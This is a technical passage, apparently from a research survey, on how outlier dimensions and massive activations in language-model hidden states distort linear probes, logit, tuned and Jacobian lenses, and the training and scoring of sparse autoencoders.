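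The standard deviations must also come from the same hidden states that the researcher later changes. Jiang notes that for the Pythia models, the standard software returns the last hidden state after the final normalization, whereas an ablation usually changes the last block's output before that normalization.

Steering needs care because a steering vector is a displacement, which is converted from standardized to raw space by multiplying by σ, while a probe's weights are converted by dividing by σ. Theodoridis and colleagues divided by σ and scaled the result to unit length. This gives the direction in which the probe's score rises fastest for a given change in the raw hidden state, and steering along it changes the outlier very little. They tested up to 50 images for each model and property, and counted a success if at least one of five steering strengths changed the description as intended.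 Success rates were 94% to 100% for the presence of an object. For the number of objects, they ranged from 43% to 98% in five of the six models, while the sixth succeeded in only 3 of 38 cases with pedestrians. The mapped-back directions clearly affected the output, but the experiment did not compare them with steering along w_z.

### Ranking neurons by probe weights

Some studies use probe weights to rank coordinates, or neurons, by importance for a property. Luo and colleagues adapted one such method, by Durrani and colleagues, to test whether the outliers in BERT and RoBERTa relate to a token's position. For each layer, they trained a linear probe without an intercept to predict which of 300 positions a token occupied.

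The toy example shows why such a ranking needs a correction for scale. All 768 coordinates are equally informative, but without a penalty the outlier's raw weight is 30 times smaller than the others, so it ranks last. Once λ/n exceeds 30, it ranks first. Ranking by the raw gap between class averages also puts it first. Multiplying each weight by the coordinate's standard deviation corrects the ranking in the unpenalized case. With a strong penalty, the probe must be trained on standardized activations. A probe without an intercept, like the one Luo and colleagues used, can also put weight on a large constant coordinate just to set the threshold.

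### What recent papers do

Theodoridis and colleagues report that most earlier work trained probes on raw activations. Recent papers are divided:

| Paper | Probe | Treatment of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang | Logistic regression, L2 penalty, C = 1 | Standardizes, then maps the direction back |
| Theodoridis and colleagues | Linear classifier trained with AdamW | Standardizes, then maps the direction back |
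| *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* | Logistic regression, L2 penalty, C = 0.1 | Standardizes, and re-applies the scaling when extracting a steering direction |
| *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* | Linear probe | Standardizes, and maps weights back to compare probes |
| *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* | Difference in means | Standardizes for models with massive activations |
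| Palit and colleagues | Difference in means | Raw direction for tracing, covariance correction for accuracy |
| *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* | Difference in means | Scales the direction to unit length |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | Logistic regression, L2 penalty, C = 1 | Raw activations |
| Li and Subramani | Ridge regression | Raw activations |

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) also fits an L2-penalized logistic regression directly to the hidden states, but with two safeguards. It tunes the penalty on held-out data, and it reads the hidden state at the last token, which avoids the extreme values that Llama models have at the first token.

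The risk is greater in Tyagi and Heimersheim's comparison of Qwen3 models of several sizes, which uses the same penalty for every model. They find that larger models often need fewer positive examples to train a good probe. In Qwen 2.5, outliers appear at every token and tend to grow with model size. If Qwen3 has the same pattern, the fixed penalty affects each model differently, and part of the trend could come from differences in activation scale. Repeating the comparison on standardized activations would test this.

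## How outlier dimensions disturb the decoding of intermediate layers

Methods called lenses take the weights that turn a model's last hidden state into a prediction and apply them to earlier layers, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. The simplest version, the logit lens, has no trainable weights. A linear probe, which is trained on labelled examples, can learn to give an outlier dimension almost no influence, but the logit lens applies whatever weights the model learned for that dimension at its final layer.

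### The logit lens step by step

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens in 2020 and tried it on GPT-2. For one token at layer l, it takes four steps:

1. Take the hidden state hₗ.
2. Apply the model's final normalization, including its learned scaling factors γ and, in LayerNorm, its biases β.
3. Multiply the result by the output matrix W_U, which holds one weight vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every vocabulary token a score, called a logit.
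4. Convert the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over the vocabulary.

LogitLens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U · norm(hₗ))

The final hidden state is hₗ plus the updates of all later layers, so the lens in effect sets those updates to zero. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), early layers tend to give diffuse predictions, which later layers narrow towards the final output. Researchers have drawn broad conclusions from such readings, including the finding, cited by Ostrow, Qian and colleagues in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), that multilingual models pass through an English-like space before they produce text in another language.

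These readings assume that an intermediate hidden state has the same format as the output layer's usual input. An outlier dimension can break this assumption by shrinking the vector's other components and adding its own bias to the output.

### How an outlier flattens the prediction

If the outlier in the toy example is exactly 100, it raises the root-mean-square of the vector from about 1 to √((767 + 10,000) / 768) = 3.74. The normalization divides by this number, so every ordinary coordinate shrinks by a factor of 3.74, and so does its contribution to the logits. LayerNorm also subtracts the vector's mean, but the mean is only 0.13 here.

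Suppose the ordinary coordinates favor one token by 12 logits over each of 49,999 others. The table shows the probability the lens assigns to that token for several values of the outlier, ignoring any direct effect the outlier has on the logits.

| Outlier before normalization | Divisor | Outlier after normalization | Probability of the favored token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 76% |
| 30 | 1.47 | 20.4 | 6.5% |
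| 70 | 2.72 | 25.8 | 0.17% |
| 100 | 3.74 | 26.7 | 0.05% |
| 130 | 4.80 | 27.1 | 0.02% |

The favored token ranks first in every row, so a researcher who only looks at the top word would not notice the distortion. Measures based on probabilities would make the layer appear to contain almost no prediction. LayerNorm can also disturb the ranking, because it adds the biases β after the division, so their contribution to the logits keeps its full size while the rest shrinks.

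If the outlier varies between tokens, so does the apparent confidence. Two tokens with equally informative ordinary coordinates get different probabilities if one has an outlier of 70 and the other 130. Confidence can also jump between layers when a late block cancels the outlier, because the divisor drops from 3.74 to 1. The lens then shows a sudden gain in confidence even if nothing else in the hidden state changed.

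Normalization treats each token separately, so unlike CKA, it cannot subtract a coordinate's average over tokens. A coordinate that is always 100 therefore flattens a token's prediction as much as one that varies across tokens and equals 100 on that token.

### How an outlier favors particular tokens

After normalization, the outlier in the toy example is 26.7, close to the maximum of √768 = 27.7. It adds

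26.7 · γₒ · wₒᵥ

to the logit of vocabulary token v, where γₒ is the scaling factor for the outlier's coordinate and wₒᵥ is the output weight that connects it to v. If the outlier is constant, this term is the same at every position in every text. It raises some words and lowers others regardless of the input, so it can change the ranking.

Suppose all scaling factors are 1 and all output weights have a typical size w with random signs. The outlier then raises or lowers a typical logit by about 26.7w, while the other 767 coordinates together change it by about 7.4w. The lens would therefore list much the same words at every position.

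A real model can avoid this with a small γₒ or small output weights, but training fits these only to the last layer's hidden states. If outliers persist to the last layer, the output weights can use them. Macocco and colleagues, for example, found that last-layer outliers favor frequent tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues and *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) both report that in many other models the extreme values have shrunk by the last layer. In those models, training never exposed the final normalization to a value of 100 in that coordinate. The reverse mismatch can also occur, when the output weights rely on a last-layer outlier that an earlier layer lacks.

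The damage depends on which tokens carry the outlier. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value alone raises a token's root-mean-square from about 0.3 to at least 41, so normalization shrinks that token's other coordinates more than a hundredfold. Other tokens still decode normally because each token is normalized separately. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, every token is affected.

### Covariance drift in Pythia 12B

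In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) examined how the statistics of hidden states change with depth in Pythia 12B. They computed each layer's covariance matrix, which contains the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair, and compared layers by the cosine similarity between these matrices. Like CKA, this measure weights directions by squared variance.

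Layer 4 introduced two outlier dimensions, which dominated the comparison for the reason shown in the toy example. There, a layer whose outlier coordinate has variance 900 has a similarity of only 0.07 to a layer in which that coordinate has variance 1, even if all the other coordinates match. Two layers that share the outlier have a similarity of 0.998, even if each spreads its ordinary variance over a different half of the coordinates.

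When Belrose and colleagues removed the two dimensions, the abrupt boundary disappeared, and the similarity between layers instead fell smoothly with the distance between them. They also found that the covariance often changes sharply at the final layer, so a mismatch between layers would affect the logit lens even in a model without outliers.

This experiment removed the outliers from the covariance comparison but not from the lens. Belrose and colleagues only conjectured that outliers might make the lens's predictions look worse than they should, given the information in the hidden states. This would be easy to test directly by deleting the outlier coordinates from the copy of the hidden state that the lens reads. Editing the copy avoids the harm that deleting them from the model itself can cause if later layers rely on them.

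Some known failures of the logit lens don't seem to come from outliers. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction at more than half of the layers was often the input token. A constant outlier favors the same words for every input, so it can't explain this pattern.

Outliers are a more plausible cause of the lens's bias. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each vocabulary token over a large body of text, once for the lens and once for the final layer, and measured the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of the small Pythia 160M and those of Pythia 12B. A fixed preference for certain words or flattened predictions would produce such a gap, but Belrose and colleagues did not trace the bias to particular coordinates.

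### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a correction. It passes the hidden state through a learned affine map, which is a matrix Aₗ plus a constant vector bₗ, and then applies the logit lens:

TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Each layer has its own map, which starts as the identity (equivalent to the plain logit lens) and is trained to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the true next token, training puts less pressure on the map to learn information that the model lacks. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

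The map can remove an outlier by setting its entry of bₗ to −100, which cancels a constant offset, or by setting the matching row of Aₗ to zero, which removes the coordinate even if it varies. Either change returns the divisor in the toy example to 1. The map can also rotate the remaining directions, which corrects for the gradual drift. Belrose and colleagues introduced bₗ because the updates of later layers may not average to zero. A block that cancels an outlier by writing −100 is an extreme example of such an update.

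The tuned lens had lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than the logit lens throughout Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, and a much smaller bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B. Training fits all the corrections together, so these gains don't measure how much of the problem came from outliers.

In another experiment, they applied the map trained for one layer of Pythia 12B to other layers and measured how much the error rose. The error rose more when the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78). It also rose more when they trained on a layer with the outlier dimensions and tested on one without them than in the opposite direction. Outliers therefore seem to matter for decoding, although layers with and without them may differ in other ways too.

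The choice of lens can reverse the sign of a correlation. Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which the lens's top answer to a question stops changing, and correlated it with how late in training Pythia 12B settled on its answer to that question. Harder questions would be expected to take both more layers and more training. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks. With the logit lens, it was −0.10 instead of 0.41 on one task and −0.34 instead of 0.59 on another. Two outlier dimensions dominate the covariance in this model, but the experiment did not isolate their effect.

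A learned map may also find information that the model does not use. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that most affect the tuned lens and removed each from the model. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. They removed each direction by setting the component along it to its average value instead of zero, because a large and nearly constant component can act as a bias term. Zeroing an outlier of this kind would damage the output even if it carried no information about the text.

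### Lenses based on average Jacobians

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in each input coordinate changes each output coordinate. The lens averages the Jacobian from layer l to the final layer over token positions, later positions and 1,000 prompts, and uses this average in place of the later layers:

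JacobianLens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jₗhₗ)), where Jₗ = E[∂h_final / ∂hₗ]

The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which Jₗ is the identity matrix. The Jacobian lens gives readable results in layers where the logit lens does not, but its output is still noisy in roughly the first third of the model.

Ostrow and colleagues show that Jₗ gives more weight to directions along which a small change grows from layer to layer, has a steady effect across positions and has the same effect in different contexts. They prove that such a direction can account for arbitrarily little or much of the activation variance. High variance alone therefore does not give an outlier a large role in Jₗ, whereas PC1 depends only on variance.

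The output of the Jacobian lens is less well protected, because the lens multiplies Jₗ by the whole hidden state, including the outlier. Suppose a late block cancels an outlier of about 100. The block reads the normalized state, in which the outlier is 25.8 if its raw value is 70 and 27.1 if it is 130, so it probably writes nearly the same correction in both cases. A nearly constant correction has a derivative close to zero and hardly appears in the Jacobian, while the residual stream passes the outlier on with a derivative of 1. The Jacobian lens would then send the outlier to the final normalization at nearly full size, although the model removes it. The tuned lens can subtract the outlier with its constant bₗ, but the Jacobian lens has no such constant. This argument rests on the formulas, not on a measurement, and it would fail for a block whose correction grows in proportion to the outlier.

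Outliers also affect how the average Jacobian can be interpreted. Ostrow and colleagues criticize Yan and colleagues (2026) for treating Jₗ as approximately the best least-squares map from the hidden state to the output. By Stein's lemma, the two agree when the inputs are normally distributed, but hidden states with massive activations are far from normal. In the toy example, the massive activation is a coordinate that equals 2,000 at one token in a thousand. If the later layers pass its value on unchanged up to 10 and cap it there, the average derivative is 0.999 while the least-squares slope is 0.005, because the extreme token barely affects the average Jacobian but almost completely determines the regression.

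Extreme tokens can still have unusual Jacobians. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) follow the reference implementation and leave out the first 16 tokens of every prompt, which are attention sinks with unusual statistics. This keeps Llama's first-token spikes out of the average, but not outliers that occur at every token.

They also use the J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey that sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the averages with fitted weights. The clustering method, k-means, uses squared distances, and in the toy example the outlier accounts for more than half of the squared distance. Unless the activations are standardized first, k-means may group tokens mostly by their outlier values.

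Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, compared the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on a Gemma 3 model with 34 layers. For each of 203 words, they measured the cosine similarity between the directions that the two lenses associate with the word. The average was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33, so the lenses agree only near the output. The Jacobian lens could decode the model's answer one or two layers earlier than the logit lens.

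At some words, such as "comfortable", the Jacobian lens showed only formatting tokens through layer 12. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to averaging over contexts, because words with more dictionary senses were harder to decode. Gemma 3's outlier dimensions could produce similar readings by consistently favoring the same tokens. However, Petrowitsch and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers even when they used it to decode directions taken from weight differences. Those directions are not hidden states and need not contain an outlier, so some of the recurring tokens probably come from the lens itself.

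### Whether the choice of lens changes the results

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, studied when measurements on an open model also hold for a closed one. In one experiment, they applied the logit lens to every layer of four Qwen 2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B on 500 yes-or-no questions. At each layer they computed the log-odds, the logit of "true" minus the logit of "false". They used r², the squared correlation across questions, to measure how well two models agreed.

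As a check, Chlenski and colleagues trained tuned lenses on separate questions and repeated the analysis on 100 held-out ones. The results changed little. The researchers call the check exploratory because it used one random seed and only some of the layers.

The check supports their conclusions about agreement between models, but it is weak evidence that the logit lens decodes individual layers correctly. If an outlier has the same value on every question, it adds a constant to the log-odds and divides the rest by a roughly constant factor. Neither change affects a correlation, so the lens could give the wrong probabilities, or even favor the wrong answer, while r² stays the same.

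In all five models, the lens's prediction came within 0.1 nats (about 0.14 bits) of the model's final prediction only in the last one to three layers. In Qwen 2.5, outliers that vanish near the end of the network could contribute to this late convergence. They are a less likely cause in Llama-3.1-8B, because the experiment applied the lens at the last token of each prompt and Llama's extreme values occur mainly at the first token.

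Chlenski and colleagues also measured how much normalization matters when a researcher deletes a sentence from the prompt to see how the answer changes. The deletion changes the hidden state directly and also changes the divisor, which rescales the whole vector. At the final layer, the effect of rescaling was 6% to 16% as large as the direct effect and opposed it in about half of the cases. The rescaling effect could be much larger at a middle layer with an outlier. In the toy example, a deletion that moves the outlier from 100 to 130 multiplies the ordinary coordinates' contribution to the log-odds by 0.78, so the sentence would appear to matter even if its removal changed nothing else.

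## How massive activations distort sparse autoencoder training and scores

The logit lens interprets a hidden state using directions the model already has, the output weights of its vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own directions from the data, usually several times as many as the hidden state has coordinates, and reconstructs each hidden state from a few of them. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each one corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as a topic or a grammatical role. SAE training minimizes squared error, and the usual quality score is that error divided by total variance. A massive activation that puts most of the variance on one direction therefore strongly influences training, makes the SAE look more accurate than it otherwise would, and affects which features look important.

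### The SAE and its two main objectives

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a hidden state x into a list z of m feature activations, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation x̂:

z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero and leaves none negative. Each column dⱼ of D is the direction of one feature, and training keeps it at length 1. The reconstruction is a constant c plus the sum of these feature directions, each multiplied by its activation zⱼ.

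A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. Its loss is the squared error alone (apart from extra terms that some recipes add to revive unused features):

L = |x − x̂|²

The older design applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and adds an L1 penalty on the activations:

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

This objective lets the number of active features differ between tokens. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) chose it in *At the Edge of Understanding* because they wanted to count how many features an unusual input activates.

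The L1 penalty makes reconstructions slightly too small. If one feature has to represent a value a, the sum (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared TopK and ReLU-plus-L1 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. With about 60 active features per token, TopK explained 89% of the variance and ReLU-plus-L1 explained 83%. But TopK limits only the number of active features and doesn't penalize large activations, which matters when one direction dominates.

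### How the score splits along PC1

The preprint by Delisle and Tan is the most detailed study of this problem. It covers ten models: GPT-2, four Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion. For each model, they collected residual-stream activations from a middle layer on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, cut into passages of at most 128 tokens, and subtracted the mean. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features and a dictionary four times as wide as the hidden state (3,072 features for GPT-2 and 14,336 for Qwen-2.5-7B). They usually trained five SAEs per model from different random seeds, but two or three in some experiments on the larger models.

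The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) splits exactly into a part along PC1 and a part outside it. Let e = x − x̂ be the error for one token. Its component e₁ along PC1 is at right angles to the remainder e⊥, so |e|² = |e₁|² + |e⊥|². The total variance V splits in the same way into V₁ and V⊥. With w₁ = V₁/V as PC1's share of the variance, and E as the average over tokens,

FVU_total = (E|e₁|² + E|e⊥|²) / V = w₁ · (E|e₁|² / V₁) + (1 − w₁) · (E|e⊥|² / V⊥)

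The two ratios are the FVU along PC1 and the content FVU:

FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

An SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly. In the models tested, error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error, so the first term nearly vanishes and

FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

Delisle and Tan call the right-hand side the dominance factor. It matched the measured ratio to within 0.2% in every model they checked.

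| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 15 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
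| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

Of the nine dictionaries, Qwen's has the lowest total FVU and Gemma-2-9B's has the highest, 180 times as large. But Qwen's has the highest content FVU. Differences in total FVU between models, or between layers with different PC1 shares, therefore mostly reflect differences in those shares.

### The Qwen-2.5-7B case

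In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.888% of the variance, so an SAE that reproduced PC1 exactly and ignored everything else would explain 99.89%. Reconstructing the content, which is the remaining 0.112%, can add at most 0.11 percentage points to that score. The real dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance, which means they captured about two thirds of the content variance. They missed the other 33% (the content FVU), and 0.33 × 0.112% = 0.037%, which is the total FVU in the table.

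The same weighting applies to the training loss. If a Qwen SAE reconstructed the PC1 component 3.3% too small at every token, the added squared error would equal all the variance outside PC1. So early in training, small improvements along PC1 lower the loss more than anything the SAE could learn about content.

The dictionaries do learn content, although the score does not show their advantage over a PCA baseline. Delisle and Tan used a baseline that represents each token by the 64 components, excluding PC1, on which it has the largest values. On Qwen, this baseline left 47% of the content variance unexplained, while the SAE left 32% unexplained on the same data.

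In one of their GPT-2 experiments, dictionaries that had collapsed still scored well. An extra penalty had left them with a median of 53 features in use and an average of 0.05 active per token. They explained none of the variance outside PC1 (a content FVU of 100%), but their total FVU was 4.6%, so by the usual score they explained more than 95% of the variance.

Vision models have the same problem. In DINOv2-base, a self-supervised image transformer, PC1 held 96% of the variance of the image-patch activations, and SAEs left 1.3% of the total variance and 34% of the content variance unexplained. In a version of the model trained with registers, which are extra tokens where it can store the extreme values, PC1 held only 4% of the variance, and SAEs left 43% of the total variance and 44% of the content variance unexplained. The total error is 33 times larger for the second model, although the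 content error is only about 28% larger.

The size of the factor depends on the text as well as the model. In GPT-2, excluding the first position of each passage lowers PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4%, so the outlier variance depends on how often first positions occur. Tokens with extreme values made up 1.4% of the GPT-2 sample because the passages were short. If only one token in 1,024 were extreme, the same formula would give a PC1 share of about 69% and a factor of about 3 instead of 32. Similarly, the ratio for a public Pythia-160M dictionary fell from 8.1 on 128-token passages to 1.5 on 2,049-token passages, while its content FVU hardly changed.

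All these measurements concern PC1, not individual outlier dimensions, and the study does not report how much of PC1 lies on single coordinates. The closest evidence in its appendices is for Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 has a cosine similarity of 0.949 (ignoring sign) with the average activation vector, and a token's position along PC1 correlates almost perfectly with the length of its hidden state. The massive activations reported earlier allow a rough estimate for LLaMA2-7B, a model outside the study. If the two affected coordinates keep their ratio of about 1.7, their direction has 74% of its squared length on one coordinate and 26% on the other. FVU does not change under rotation, so the FVU split above holds whether PC1 is one coordinate or a mixture of many.

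### The most important features recur least

Researchers often test how much a model depends on a feature by replacing the model's hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction, setting that feature to zero, and measuring how much the next-token loss rises. Delisle and Tan ranked the features of each dictionary by this increase and then checked whether the top 50 also appeared in SAEs trained from other seeds.

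They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of any feature in the other dictionary. The threshold comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). That paper's rule was stricter because it paired the features of two SAEs one to one and required both the encoder and decoder weights to match.

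In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features drawn at random. The top 50 also rarely recurred in four other models, at rates of 13% in Pythia-160M, 6% in Pythia-1.4B, 4% in Pythia-6.9B and 6% in Qwen-2.5-7B, while the rates for whole dictionaries ranged from 48% to 63%. Across the models, the rate for the top 50 fell as the first principal component's share of the variance rose, with a correlation of −0.93.

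The reversal occurs only at the top of the ranking. In GPT-2, 46% of the 150 most important features recurred, close to the dictionary's average of 47%, and 60% of the top 300 did. Over all features, importance and recurrence had a weak positive rank correlation of 0.11 to 0.19 in every model. But researchers pick features from the top of such rankings to trace circuits or change a model's behaviour, so the error affects the features they use.

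### How different runs tile PC1

To find out what these features were, Delisle and Tan measured each feature's alignment with PC1 as the squared cosine between the two directions. Features with an alignment below 0.01 recurred at the ordinary rate. Features with intermediate alignment, starting at 0.01 or 0.03 depending on the model, recurred in at most 2.6% of cases. Delisle and Tan call these features tiles because together they cover PC1. Each dictionary had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the features in use. A few dictionaries also had one or two features with an alignment above 0.6, and these appeared in every run.

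Tiles exist because a signal along a single direction has infinitely many exact sparse decompositions. Suppose the hidden state is x = av, where v is a unit vector and a is positive. One feature pointing along v reproduces it with activation a. Now choose any unit vector u at right angles to v and any angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, and define two features

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

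If both features have the activation a/(2 cos θ), their parts along u cancel and their sum is exactly av. Every choice of u and θ gives a different pair with zero error, and two active features fit easily within a budget of 64. If one training run settles on u and another on a vector u′ at right angles to it, any feature from the first pair has a cosine similarity of cos²θ with any from the second. At angles above about 33 degrees, this similarity is below 0.7, so no feature in one pair would count as shared with the other, even though both runs reconstruct av exactly.

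Cancellation also explains why single tiles look so important. Take two tiles with an alignment of 0.01, so that cos θ = 0.1. Each needs an activation of 5a. Removing both gives a squared error of a². Removing only one gives 25a², almost all of it along u rather than PC1, because nothing cancels the remaining tile's sideways part.

The real dictionaries fit this account. Delisle and Tan split each top-50 feature's contribution into a part along PC1 and a remainder, then removed only the remainder. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the full increase in loss in GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They also measured cancellation as the sum of the squared lengths of the features' contributions outside PC1, divided by the squared length of their sum. This ratio was 0.89 to 0.99 for random groups of features, but for the PC1-aligned groups it was 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B and 457 in Qwen.

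In Qwen, the components along PC1 accounted for only about 5% of the summed damage when the top 50 features were removed one at a time. Removing just those components from all 50 at once raised the loss by 4.4 nats, compared with 5.7 for removing the features entirely. Each feature carries a small part of PC1, a direction the model depends heavily on.

Tiles also take up active features that an SAE could use for other information. On the 1% to 3% of tokens with extreme values, standard SAEs in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active features on directions aligned with PC1. On ordinary tokens they used 1 to 3 in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B but 27 in Qwen, leaving 37 for everything else. Training an SAE with PC1 removed, a method called the PC1 bypass, lowered Qwen's content FVU from 33% to 22%. About two thirds of that improvement came from the tokens with extreme values.

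Features aligned with PC1 can make the standard importance ranking misleading. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict where the feature was active. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In GPT-2, the 100 most important features scored 0.47 and 100 random ones scored 0.75. With the two language models swapped, the gap shrank to 0.67 against 0.71. They also tried to flip a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five features chosen from the top 50. With the standard ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. Excluding features aligned with PC1 from the same dictionary's ranking raised the success rates to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively. It also raised the recurrence of the top 50 to between 77.5% and 96% across the models.

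The proof applies only to a signal that contains nothing but PC1. It shows that infinitely many exact solutions exist, but not that a real SAE can swap one for another without increasing reconstruction error. Delisle and Tan retrained only the PC1-aligned features from 40 random starts, across eight models, and none of the runs came within 1% of the original reconstruction error. Tiles may therefore help reconstruct content as well as PC1. When they initialized one GPT-2 feature along PC1, the median number of tiles fell from 65 to 1 and the top 50 recurred at 68%, but content FVU rose from 14.9% to 16.5%. Many more features also went unused in those runs, which may account for part of the increase in FVU.

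### Why a penalty on activation size removes the freedom

The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the activations. That sum is a for a feature aligned with v and a/cos θ for the tilted pair, which is always larger and grows without limit as the features tilt away from v. By the triangle inequality, no set of unit-length features with positive activations can reproduce av with a sum below a, and only features that point exactly along v achieve a sum of a. TopK alone does not distinguish the aligned feature from the pair.

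Delisle and Tan tested this by adding a penalty of strength β to the TopK loss on GPT-2 and changing nothing else. The last column gives the number of features with a PC1 alignment between 0.01 and 0.3.

| β | Top 50 shared | Whole dictionary shared | Active features | Content FVU | Partly aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 45.8% | 64.0 | 13.94% | 65 |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 47.9% | 64.0 | 13.89% | 97 |
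| 0.1 | 52.1% | 51.2% | 63.8 | 13.87% | 461 |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 57.3% | 63.5 | 13.87% | 1,307 |

The top 50 became reproducible with almost no loss of sparsity or reconstruction quality. In Pythia-1.4B, sharing rose from 10% without a penalty to 94% at β = 0.1.

The last column doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory, in which the penalty replaces all tiles with one aligned feature. Partly aligned features multiplied twentyfold and still made up 73% of the top 50, but different runs now found the same ones. To check that this agreement didn't come only from the shared PC1 component, Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the matched pairs of features. The average cosine similarity of what remained rose from 0.17 to 0.83 in GPT-2 as β went from 0 to 0.3.

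The triangle inequality may explain the extra features too. If a token has components of size 1 along both PC1 and some content direction, the penalty is 2 for two separate features but √2, or about 1.41, for a single feature pointing between them. The penalty is therefore lower for features that combine the two directions wherever their components occur together in a fixed proportion. The study did not test this explanation.

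The right penalty strength depends on the training recipe. The collapsed GPT-2 dictionaries described above also used β = 0.3, in a separate experiment that limited the size of each gradient step.

### How the objectives compare

If tiling occurs because the objective doesn't penalize activation size, the amount of tiling under other objectives should depend on what they penalize. BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more features than others. JumpReLU turns a feature off when its activation is below a threshold, which this study set on a schedule instead of learning. A Gated SAE computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and penalizes only the first. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 that recurs in other runs.

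| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU-plus-L1 | Whole TopK dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 | 46 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 11 | 100 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 | 66 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 99 | 63 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10 | 18 | 26 | 15 | 97 | 62 |
| Pythia-160M | 9 | 10 | 15 | 87 | 97 | 49 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 81 | 73 | 76 | 79 | 97 | 58 |
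| Gemma-2-9B | 90 | 90 | 75 | 63 | 95 | 58 |

ReLU with an L1 penalty scored at least 95% in every case. The three objectives that don't penalize activation size scored below the dictionary average in every model whose first principal component explains at least 93% of the variance.

The Gated results are erratic. In Pythia-6.9B, for example, raising the gate penalty only from 7 to 8 increased sharing from 15% to 77%. But the Gated results also offer the cleanest test of the mechanism, because the two computations have some separate weights. On GPT-2, adding a penalty on activation size increased sharing from 11% to 89% when the penalty adjusted only the weights controlling size, but left sharing at 10% when the penalty adjusted only the weights that both computations share.

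This comparison ranked only the 1,500 features with the largest average squared activation, so its TopK column does not exactly match the full rankings. The gap is largest for Llama-3.1-8B, whose top 50 features recurred at a rate of 56% in this comparison and 39.5% when the researchers ranked every feature.

### Models and layers that escape

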